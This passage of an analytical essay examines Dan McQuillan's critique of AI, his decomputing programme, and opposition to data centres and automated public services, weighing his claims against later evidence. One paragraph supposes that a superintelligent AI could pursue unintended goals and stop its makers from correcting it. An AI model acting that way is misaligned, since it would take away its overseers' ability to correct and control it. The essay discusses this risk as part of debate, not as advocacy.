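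He had even less hope for state regulation. Governments ran the welfare and border systems he objected to, and he told Computer Weekly that he saw a continuity between existing governments and the "more fascistic" ones he expected.

Cabello Fernández-Delgado admired the book but disagreed with McQuillan about the European Union's data protection law. When he wrote his review, Meta had not launched its social network Threads in the EU, which he attributed largely to the company's fear of lawsuits from the privacy group noyb. Meta launched Threads there in December 2023, about five months after its American launch, and let Europeans browse it without a profile. The law therefore seems to have delayed Threads and changed its terms slightly, a much smaller effect than he suggested.

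Britain is a better counterexample. The notes to McQuillan's Tech Won't Save Us interview mention that the government had to scrap an algorithm for visa applications and many councils had dropped algorithms from their welfare systems. The Home Office gave up the visa tool in 2020 after campaigners sued, so legal action can sometimes end a system. Cabello Fernández-Delgado thought such lawsuits fitted well with the collective action McQuillan wanted.

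### From restructuring to abolition

McQuillan described resistance differently at different times, so what he meant by "resist" is harder to establish. In 2021 he wrote that people still had "the possibility of reforming the structures, such as AI". According to the publisher's blurb for his 2022 book, he wanted readers to "resist AI as we know it and restructure it".

On the podcast that summer he compared AI to a fighter plane, which he said nobody could just take and use for good. He didn't want to abandon everything engineers had learned from building AI, but he wanted people to start again from different problems and to have a say in defining them. He asked what technology could do for the common good and said that AI as currently built could do nothing for it, so "let's think again". He also said he loved playing with image generators.

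ChatGPT came out that November. By March 2023 he had "nothing good to say about large language models", the systems behind chatbots, and he described himself as "a rejectionist or an abolitionist". AI abolitionists want to end AI as it is now built rather than try to make it fairer. In June he told Computer Weekly that he would "basically write off AI as we currently know it", because he could not see it getting better under existing social arrangements.

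These statements conflict less than they seem to, because McQuillan used "AI" to mean the software, the institutions that use it and the assumptions behind it. Replacing those institutions and assumptions would end AI in his sense, even if some of the computing survived. Schneider, in his review *Resisting AI*, read the book as abolitionist but noticed an "olive branch" to AI in its last pages. McQuillan wrote there that AI could be part of social change if it replaced "optimization with commonization", which roughly means treating things as shared resources. Schneider added that McQuillan was reluctant to call the result AI.

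The fighter plane is a good comparison for a system that an agency has built to find and punish people, but a poor one for machine learning in general, which has many uses, including the clinical tools that McQuillan himself thought valuable in 2017. A jet engine would be closer, since it can also power an airliner.

### Why he wrote the book

McQuillan said on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us that he had originally agreed to write a book called "AI for Good". He worked in a computing department and knew the social sector, so he thought he could help bring about AI in the public interest. As he studied how AI worked, he went through "a series of negative revelations". It looked to him like free-market economics in another form, and then like "an austerity machine". He said he wrote the book partly because the far right was rising at the same time as AI. In his June 2023 essay *Predicted benefits,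 proven harms*, he wanted to head off a convergence between Silicon Valley and far-right politics.

In July he gave another reason (McQuillan and Megson-Smith, 2023). He said a book about making AI fairer would have been fine when he started, but nobody was writing a book against the technology. The two explanations are compatible, and both are recollections. There is some earlier evidence for the political one, because he was already talking about fascism in April 2019.

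In the June essay, McQuillan also dismissed the fear that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, could destroy humanity. He wrote that deep learning was not leading to such a system and that the subject took attention away from everyday harms. In July he called it "a bullshit concern". He saw the threat to people's survival as already here, as the title of a podcast conversation with him, Solarpunk Now!'s *AI is Already Existential*, suggests. People who take the risk of extinction seriously answer that a system more capable than its makers could pursue goals they never intended and stop them from correcting it, and that people can work on this problem without ignoring present harms. In May 2023 the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among hundreds who signed a statement ranking the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. McQuillan may have been right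 that the subject drew attention away from everyday harms, but whether the risk is real depends on how capable AI becomes, and AI has advanced far faster since 2023 than his phrase "bullshit engines" would suggest.

### Councils, strikes and the Lucas Plan

McQuillan's alternative in the book is workers' councils and people's councils, supported by mutual aid, meaning people helping each other directly. His main precedent was again the Lucas Plan, which he valued because the workers questioned what their skills were for instead of only asking to keep their jobs. In 2023 he told Computer Weekly that the response to AI should fall somewhere between the Lucas engineers and the Luddites, the English textile workers who began breaking machines in 1811 to protect their pay and conditions. He recommended direct action, such as opposing new data centres in places short of water, and community projects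 that put technology to better use. He also suggested citizens' juries to control AI in housing and welfare, although Andrus and tang noted that the book distinguishes his councils from such juries.

McQuillan's technical suggestions were less developed. He was interested in the cybernetics of Stafford Beer, who studied how organisations can give local groups autonomy and still coordinate over larger areas. Schneider found a reference on the book's last page to Project Cybersyn, the computer system Beer designed in the 1970s to help Salvador Allende's government run Chile's economy. This is an odd precedent for McQuillan to cite, because he had so little faith in governments.

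Most reviewers thought this was the weakest part of the book. Andrus and tang had hoped McQuillan would explore what a prototype of anti-fascist AI might be, and Stürmer and Carrigan found his language here "frustratingly metaphysical". Selkälä judged the book "less of a theory and more of a Manifesto". McQuillan said in 2023 that it was neither a programme nor a manifesto. The other reviewers' complaints tend to support him, since a manifesto would normally contain clearer demands.

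Schneider doubted whether assemblies could work, given their poor record against large technology companies and authoritarian states. He pointed out that the nearest thing to a major victory over corporate AI was the 2023 strike by the Writers Guild of America, a conventional trade union. The writers, like the Lucas engineers, had skills that their employers needed. In 2019 McQuillan had suggested that people without that leverage might gain some by organising with the workers who build the systems. Protests by staff at Google, Amazon and Microsoft encouraged him. Google employees had objected to a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and in 2018 the company decided not to renew it.

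## Decomputing and the move beyond criticism of AI, 2024 to 2026

After the book came out, McQuillan paid more attention to the electricity, water and land that AI uses. In September 2023 the design studio Superflux imagined an "Ecological Intelligence Agency", in which AI would explain the condition of rivers and advise policymakers. McQuillan replied that rivers did not need AI to speak for them. HOLO's *AI Critic Dan McQuillan Rebuts Proposed Ecological AI* (2023) quotes his complaint that "you can't discuss sewage without mentioning privatization and debt".

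By June 2024, when he spoke at a workshop on the ecology of AI in Malmö, Sweden, McQuillan was calling his alternative decomputing. He described it as "a logic for resisting datacentres" and argued for "computing within limits", according to HOLO's *Dan McQuillan Considers the (Terrible) Ecology of AI* (2024). In 2016 he had borrowed Illich's idea of conviviality without saying what limit he would set, but now he at least had a target in the very large data centre.

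Ben Tarnoff had made a similar argument in The Guardian's *To decarbonize we must decomputerize*, which also praised the Luddites. McQuillan's programme goes beyond cutting emissions. In *Responsible AI means Decomputing*, he began with "less computing" but also objected to how AI exploits data and labour, so a data centre run entirely on wind power would not satisfy him.

### Opposing data centres

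In January 2025 the British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which proposed "AI Growth Zones" where data centre developers would get land and power. McQuillan (2025), in *Labour's AI Action Plan*, responded that people should refuse these data centres, replace technological fixes with care, and build other infrastructure from convivial technologies.

His environmental case was mostly about local harm. A "hyperscale" data centre typically holds more than 5,000 servers and needs a lot of electricity, as well as water for cooling. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed American sites of five gigawatts, the output of about five nuclear reactors. Where the grid could not keep up, companies were turning to gas turbines. In west London, data centres were competing with new housing for electricity, and in 2022 the city's government warned developers that some might wait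 until 2035 for a connection. McQuillan wrongly described this delay as a temporary ban on new housing, which he said was imposed because data centres had taken the available supply.

The plans have grown since then. Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture* describes the Stratos Project, announced in April 2026 for a rural valley in Utah. Its 60 or so buildings would use nine gigawatts, twice as much electricity as the whole state uses now. Globally the problem looks smaller. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. Although that share is rising, McQuillan's argument is stronger about the places that have to host data centres than about the climate.

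In *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover*, McQuillan wanted local people to fight these projects through their own assemblies instead of "fruitlessly appealing to existing authorities". A dispute in Chile suggests that they may need to do both. Residents of Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, organised against a water-intensive Google data centre. In February 2024 an environmental court partly withdrew the project's permit and told Google to consider how climate change would affect the local aquifer. That September, Google announced that it would start again on the same site with an air-cooled design. The residents' campaign mattered, but it took a court to make Google change the plan.

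### Taking automation out of services

McQuillan calls another part of the programme "deautomatisation", which in a public service means handing work back from software to people. His best example is an online learning platform backed by Mark Zuckerberg's philanthropic company. In 2018 students at a Brooklyn school walked out in protest and wrote to Zuckerberg that they were "learning very little to nothing". The school dropped the platform for the two older year groups but kept it for the younger ones. McQuillan mistakenly placed the events in California, where the platform came from, and overstated the result by crediting the students with getting rid of it.

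The students had an alternative because their teachers were in the building. A benefits office that has already cut its staff would find it harder to give up AI. If it switches off the software that sorts its claims, somebody has to read them, and claimants may wait longer for their money. McQuillan argues that the shortage of staff is the real problem and that AI gives governments an excuse not to fix it. He described putting AI into services without paying for more teachers and doctors as "structural violence", meaning harm that institutions do by keeping people from what they need. His argument supports hiring people before removing the software, though he does not insist on that order.

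### Councils and convivial tools

McQuillan still wanted people's councils to make these decisions, and he now suggested they might come from union branches, parent-teacher associations and activist groups. He also gave them a new purpose after Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) took control of computer systems across the US government in 2025. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, DOGE staff used a language model to help review 76,000 contracts within 30 days, with instructions to mark diversity programmes as "munchable", or fit to cancel. McQuillan concluded that centralised, digitised institutions are easy to capture because anyone who gets the passwords can control everything. In his lecture *Decomputing as Resistance*, he hoped that local decision-making could prevent another "computationally-assisted coup d'etat".

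It is hard to see how a parent-teacher association could have stopped DOGE. McQuillan himself noted that the government had previously kept its databases separate to prevent abuses of power. Laws and technical barriers kept them apart for decades. The failure of those safeguards in 2025 is a reason to strengthen them as well as to organise outside the state, which is hard to reconcile with his view since 2015 that privacy law is futile as a strategy.

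McQuillan suggests that a council judge a technology using the "matrix of convivial technology", designed by the degrowth researcher Andrea Vetter. The matrix has five questions about a tool: how it affects relations between people, who has access to it, how easily people can adapt it, what it does to living things, and whether it suits its purpose. A group asks these questions separately about the tool's materials, manufacture and use, and the infrastructure it needs.

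Suppose social workers are considering software that writes up their interviews. It might score well on the matrix for use, because it leaves them more time with families. If it depends on a distant company's data centre, it scores badly for infrastructure and adaptability. A small open-source program on an office laptop would do the same job and score better on both. That program would also use machine learning, so a council that applied the matrix honestly might accept some of the technology that McQuillan wants to abolish.

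Guenot and Vetter (2022), in *Digital technologies*, discuss two existing examples of this sort of computing. *Low-Tech Magazine* runs its website from a solar-powered server and accepts that the site will go offline after too many cloudy days. Decidim, which began in Barcelona, is open-source software that cities and associations use to debate proposals and vote on them. In a 2025 article on environmental peacebuilding, the use of shared environmental concerns to reduce conflict, McQuillan likewise recommended low-power infrastructure, salvage and repair. This sort of computing won't suit everyone, since hospitals, for example, can't go offline for a cloudy week.

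### The GKN factory

McQuillan cited the GKN car parts plant at Campi Bisenzio, near Florence, as an example of people building something better. In July 2021 its owners dismissed more than 400 workers by email. The workers occupied the plant, and in September a court blocked the dismissals because the company had bypassed their union. A new owner took over that winter but did not restart production. The workers then worked with sympathetic researchers on a plan to make cargo bikes and solar panels. They formed a co-operative and raised more than €1 million in pledges to buy shares.

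McQuillan wrote as if the switch to making bikes and panels had already happened. By spring 2025 the co-operative had built some cargo bikes but had not begun full production, and most of the workers had finally lost their jobs. The regional government had passed a law to help a public consortium take over sites like this one, so the plan's future depended partly on the state.

GKN is still a better precedent than the Lucas Plan in one respect, because the workers occupied the factory and made some of the products they had proposed. The GKN case didn't involve computing, but McQuillan wants people to decide about data centres and software the way these workers decided about their products.

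### AI as a symptom

In *Resisting AI*, McQuillan mainly started with how machine learning works and argued from there to what institutions would do with it. His later work starts with the institutions. In *AI is a Morbid Symptom of the Interregnum*, the announcement of a talk that March, McQuillan (2026) called AI "functionally incapable of delivering on its claims" and asked why governments and investors kept pouring money into it. The title refers to the Italian communist Antonio Gramsci, who wrote that morbid symptoms appear when an old order is dying and a new one cannot yet be born. McQuillan thinks the dying order is neoliberalism, the free-market politics of the past four decades, and that its leaders have chosen AI because they have no real solution to its crises.

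He calls what they are doing "total mobilisation", a phrase the German writer Ernst Jünger used in 1930 for a state turning its whole society towards war. His book chapter *AI Infrastructures, Total Mobilisation and Decomputing* (2025) uses it to connect the building of AI infrastructure with the rise of the far right. In his view, the Labour government was a milder example because it wanted to direct every resource towards growth and had little patience with people too ill to work. He also rejects the idea that Europe should build its own AI to avoid depending on American companies. *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* (2026) argues that this "digital sovereignty" would help the far right because it keeps the same large systems and adds nationalism.

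In September 2026, McQuillan brought the programme together in *Beyond AI*. He argues that existing systems are breaking down and that more and more people will be unable to rely on the services they need every day. He expects authoritarians to offer to restore order, possibly through a war economy, and argues that people will have less reason to accept if they have already begun to organise care and essential services for themselves. This is the same prefigurative politics he applied to a protest camp in 2011, now extended to electricity and social care.

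The framework comes from degrowth, a movement that wants rich societies to produce and consume less while improving people's lives. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025) stresses that digital degrowth means democratically redirecting the whole sector towards well-being and equality, within ecological limits, as well as buying fewer devices. For McQuillan, this answers the complaint that he only criticises, because a degrowth movement has to say which services it would keep and who would run them.

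He then has to explain how people could take over an essential service without first taking over the state. One of his answers is destituent power, which people exercise when they withdraw from an institution and meet their needs in some other way, so that it loses its power over them. Political theorists contrast this with constituent power, the ability to found a new order, which is what revolutionaries normally want to do. The best-known theorist of destituent power is Agamben, whose "state of exception" McQuillan had used in 2015. Members of a renewable energy co-operative, for example, can depend less on a power company without winning an election. But withdrawal is easiest for people who have savings, skills and time, and someone on dialysis cannot withdraw from a hospital.

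McQuillan's other answer is British cybernetics. Cybernetics is the study of how machines, animals and organisations regulate themselves through feedback. In 1948 the psychiatrist Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine made of four connected units. When a disturbance pushed a unit outside its safe range, that unit kept changing its own settings at random until the whole machine was stable again. The machine had no central controller and did not need to predict the disturbance. The historian Pickering presents the work of Ashby, Stafford Beer and others as models for a different future. According to *The science of the unknowable*, Beer's projects all reflect the belief that the world can always surprise us and that nobody can master it through knowledge. This likely appeals to McQuillan because he had been criticising institutions for trusting predictions since 2015.

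Ashby's law of requisite variety is also an argument for local control. Suppose a service faces 12 kinds of problem, each needing its own response, and head office allows only three responses. The service will mishandle at least nine kinds. Local staff who can choose from all 12 responses could deal with every kind. Beer designed organisations in which local units handled what they could and passed on the rest. But a supporter of AI could use the same law, since a language model can respond in far more ways than an official with a form.

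Cybernetics also has a reputation for control from above. The Institute for Anarchist Studies' *Anarchist Cybernetics* acknowledges this but notes that the British anarchist Colin Ward saw support for self-organisation in cybernetics as early as 1966. The best practical evidence comes from Beer's Project Cybersyn in Chile, whose telex network helped the government keep supplies moving during a truck owners' strike in 1972. But the state ran the network, which did not survive the coup a year later. McQuillan claims only that his plan is plausible, and the history supports that limited claim.

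### Can AI deliver on its promises?

*Beyond AI* repeats the claim that AI cannot deliver on its promises. This is wrong as a statement about what the software can do. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture that, for points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. The result also undermines McQuillan's January 2025 judgement that claims about AI systems that would reason, plan and act for themselves "already seem dated and discredited".

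Hurricane forecasting is a harder case for McQuillan because it is a public service. Michael Lowry (September 2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found that Google DeepMind's model predicted that season's storm paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30 per cent at five days. Better forecasts give people more time to evacuate. AI weather models usually need much less computing to make a forecast than older models that simulate atmospheric physics, though they learn from data that those simulations helped produce.

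AI's economic promises have held up less well. McKinsey (August 2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit was flat at 37 per cent. This supports McQuillan's suspicion that investors have paid for more than they are getting. However, 37 per cent is still more than a third of companies, and a company can benefit from AI without higher profits if competition makes it pass the savings on to customers. Profit is also an odd measure for McQuillan to rely on, given his criticism of growth.

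McQuillan was right that Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists was mistaken. He may also be right that AI won't repair a health service with crumbling buildings and too few doctors. AI's ability to prove geometry theorems or forecast storms is little evidence either way.

Some of his case depends on AI failing. He treats investment in AI as something only a political crisis can explain, but if the technology works, investors have an ordinary reason to fund it. He also claims that AI can't really replace jobs and that employers use "shoddy emulations" as an excuse to weaken workers' rights. If AI can do the work, those workers face a bigger threat than he described, and his explanation of it is wrong.

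The rest of McQuillan's case would hold even if AI worked well. A data centre competes with its neighbours for water and electricity however useful its software is. Only a few companies can afford to build the largest models, and they gain power over any public service that relies on one. An accurate prediction can still be used to deny someone a benefit for reasons they can't challenge. Success would make some of these problems worse, because companies would build more data centres and governments would find them harder to refuse. People who refused AI would also be giving up something useful.

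### Can refusal work?

Alice Cecile, a programmer and scientist who shares many of McQuillan's fears, doubts that refusing AI can work. In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, Cecile (2026) writes that people cannot uninvent AI or "boycott it out of existence", and can barely regulate it in any way that matters. She thinks such efforts might help but would not solve the problem, and that people should adapt to AI even if they don't adopt it. She treats refusal as a collective action problem, because someone who stops using AI bears all the disadvantages of doing without it, while everyone else keeps using it and the industry is barely affected.

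McQuillan's best answer is that decomputing is collective action rather than a consumer boycott. A data centre needs a particular piece of land, a grid connection and usually a permit, so a few hundred organised residents can obstruct it in a way that a few hundred former customers can't. Teachers or nurses who refuse a system together can also make it unusable in their workplace. *Beyond AI* argues that people can reclaim essential services whether or not the wider order collapses. On that view, a town could benefit from its own energy or care co-operative even if AI continued everywhere else.

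This is a good reply to the charge that refusal is pointless, but it concedes a lot. A developer who meets resistance in one town can move to a town with less money and fewer lawyers, which is why McQuillan wants decomputing to be an "assembly point" for environmental, feminist and decolonial movements. He has not shown that such an alliance could slow the industry as a whole. If advanced AI endangers everyone, a town that keeps out a data centre is no safer than its neighbours. McQuillan does not accept that danger, and in January 2025 he traced the belief in artificial general intelligence to Victorian eugenics. But we can't predict how capable the machines will become from the history of the idea, and a community that refuses them will still have to live with what other people build.
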